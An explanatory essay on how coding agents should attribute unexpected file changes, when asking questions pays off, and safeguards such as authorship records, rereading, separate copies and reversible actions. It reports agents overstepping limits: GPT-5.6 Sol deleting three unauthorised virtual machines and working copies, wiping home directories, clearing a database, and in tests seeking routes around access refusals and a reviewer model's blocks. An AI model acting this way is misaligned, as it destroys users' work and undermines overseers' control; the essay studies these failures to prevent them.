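If a formatter made the change, an agent that assumes a person made it is wrong, but keeping the change is usually harmless. Asking about it is more of a problem. Suppose a formatter makes 90 of every 100 unexpected changes in a project and people make the other ten, three of which are accidental losses. If restoring an accidental loss earns 1 point and each question loses 0.1, asking about all 100 changes earns 3 points and loses 10, while asking only about the ten that people made earns the same 3 and loses 1.

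The agent can often identify changes made by a formatter without guessing at anyone's intentions. It can run the formatter on a copy of the file as it last saved it, then compare the result with the current file. If the two are identical, the formatter accounts for the whole difference.

An agent that presumes unexpected changes are the user's will treat another agent's work as if the user had done it. If two agents share a folder and both follow this rule, each will protect the other's half-finished code. If one leaves a broken function behind, the other may build on it, or both may stop and wait for the user. An agent can also mistake its own changes from an earlier session for the user's if it doesn't recognise them.

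If the user made the change by mistake, an agent that correctly attributes it to the user still misjudges what the user wanted. For example, if a researcher ran a clean-up command in the wrong folder, the agent would work around the missing files. It might remove every reference to them so that the program runs again, which would make the deletion look deliberate to the next person who opens the folder.

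The second and third rules still require the agent to use judgment. An unexpected change to a file that seems unrelated falls under both, so the agent has to decide whether to ignore it or stop. The agent can't tell whether a change is related to its task just by checking which files it has edited, because a changed setting in a file it never opened may affect everything it does.

According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. OpenAI warns that this can make it stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. OpenAI also says that in Codex, Astra can ask a question and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions.

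Asking a question this way doesn't stop all the work. When the researcher's files are missing, the agent could ask about them and meanwhile work on a part of the project that never uses them. But it has to be right about which work doesn't depend on the files. If it spends two hours summarizing the remaining data and then learns that the missing files held the newest results, it will have to redo the summary.

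### When agents destroy work

Some losses happen because an agent misjudges what its user wants. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. When the agent couldn't find the three names where it looked, it chose three other machines without asking, stopped their processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

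The names might have been missing because the machines were listed elsewhere, because somebody had already deleted them, or because the user had got the names wrong. Only a mistake in the names could justify deleting other machines, and even then the agent would have had to know which ones the user meant. The user's permission covered three named machines, so the agent had no good reason to extend it to three others.

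OpenAI attributes much of this behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. In simulations of internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, although the rate remained low. Instructions that stressed persistence could make the problem worse. Assuming permission is especially risky in a shared folder, because people don't normally leave notes forbidding colleagues to delete their work.

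Other losses are accidental. In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said this had happened in "a handful" of cases, when users gave the model full access to their computers without a sandbox, which limits what a program can touch. The model accidentally wiped the whole home directory while trying to overwrite $HOME, a setting that normally holds the location of a user's personal files.

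The investor Matt Shumer said he had lost "almost ALL" the files on his Mac. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes his screenshot, which showed the agent running a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode. In another user's screenshot, the agent admitted that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables of a database.

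These accounts are first-hand, and the screenshots show what the agent did or what it reported afterwards. They don't show how often such incidents happen, and an agent's explanation of its own error may be wrong. But if OpenAI's account of the home directories is right, the agent knew that its user wanted to keep the files, so a better model of the user's preferences would not have saved them. Both this error and Claude Code's deletion of 48,000 files resemble Norman's slips.

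The difference affects which remedy would work. The virtual machines might have survived if the agent had read its permission more narrowly or asked which machines the user meant. In the $HOME cases, asking would not have helped unless the question had included the exact command, because a user who agreed to let the agent "set up a temporary directory" would have had no reason to expect any loss.

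Both kinds of loss can also mislead whoever finds the result. A second agent that finds an empty home directory might conclude that someone deliberately cleared the computer for a new owner.

### Records, checks and copies

The simplest way to reduce the need to guess is to record who changed what. An agent can save the name and contents of every file it writes and compare them with what it finds later. Any difference then comes from somebody or something else. This would help the agent remove its own work and leave the user's, provided the record survives when the agent compresses its memory.

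An agent's record of its own changes has to cover every way of changing a file. More than 45% of the agents' actions in SWE-chat were shell commands. A single command can alter hundreds of files without using the agent's editing tool, and if the record includes only changes made with that tool, the agent will mistake the rest for the user's. The agent may also record the user's unfinished edits as its own work if it commits everything in the folder at the end of a task.

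Even a perfect record doesn't show whether the researcher meant to run a clean-up command in that folder, though a command she ran in the neighbouring folder a minute earlier might be a clue.

Rereading a file before writing to it keeps an agent from overwriting changes it hasn't seen. Suppose the agent reads a file at 10:00, the user corrects a figure at 10:05, and the agent saves its version at 10:10. The user's correction is lost, although the agent never decided to revert it. If, before saving, the agent compares the current file with the version it read, it will notice the correction and can add its changes to the new version. The check and the save have to happen as a single step, though, or the user may make another edit between them. Rereading one file also doesn't reveal that a related file has changed.

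Separate working copies give more protection. The agent and the user each work in their own copy of the project and combine the results later. Neither can overwrite the other's unfinished work, and both versions still exist when a conflict appears. But the two sets of changes may be incompatible, as they often were when two agents worked in parallel without knowing about each other. Separate copies also don't protect shared resources such as a database. And they are safe only if agents leave one another's copies alone, which doesn't always happen. GPT-5.6 Sol's removals from the wrong virtual machines included working copies of this kind.

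Reversible actions limit the damage when other safeguards fail. An agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or save a snapshot before running a command whose effects it can't predict. This protects against plain errors as well as misread intentions, because nobody has to foresee what will go wrong. But somebody has to notice the loss before the snapshot expires, and restoring files can't take back an email or undo what other people have done based on the wrong files.

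| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship record | Shows who or what made a change | Whether they meant it |
| Rereading before writing | Keeps the agent from overwriting newer edits | Changes in other files |
| Separate working copy | Keeps unfinished work apart | Conflicts when the copies are combined |
| Reversible actions | Allow recovery after any kind of error | Losses nobody notices in time |

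External limits on the agent can also help. OpenAI says that when Codex runs on a user's computer, it can edit files only in the current workspace by default. This should stop a command from wiping a home directory, but not from discarding the user's edits inside the workspace. A second model can also review risky commands before they run. It may be able to use the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol described its planned deletions and reversions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did.

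Such limits work less well if the agent looks for ways around them. In one test, OpenAI measured what agents do when they meet a barrier, such as a message refusing access. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. When a second model had blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. An agent that got around a read-only setting could change the file without learning why a colleague had protected it.

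Records also help an agent ask a useful question. A researcher who doesn't know that she ran a command in the wrong folder may not understand a message asking whether the recent changes were intentional. She can answer much more easily if the agent tells her that a clean-up command from her account removed five files from the project at 9:14, lists the files, and says it has put copies in a separate folder.
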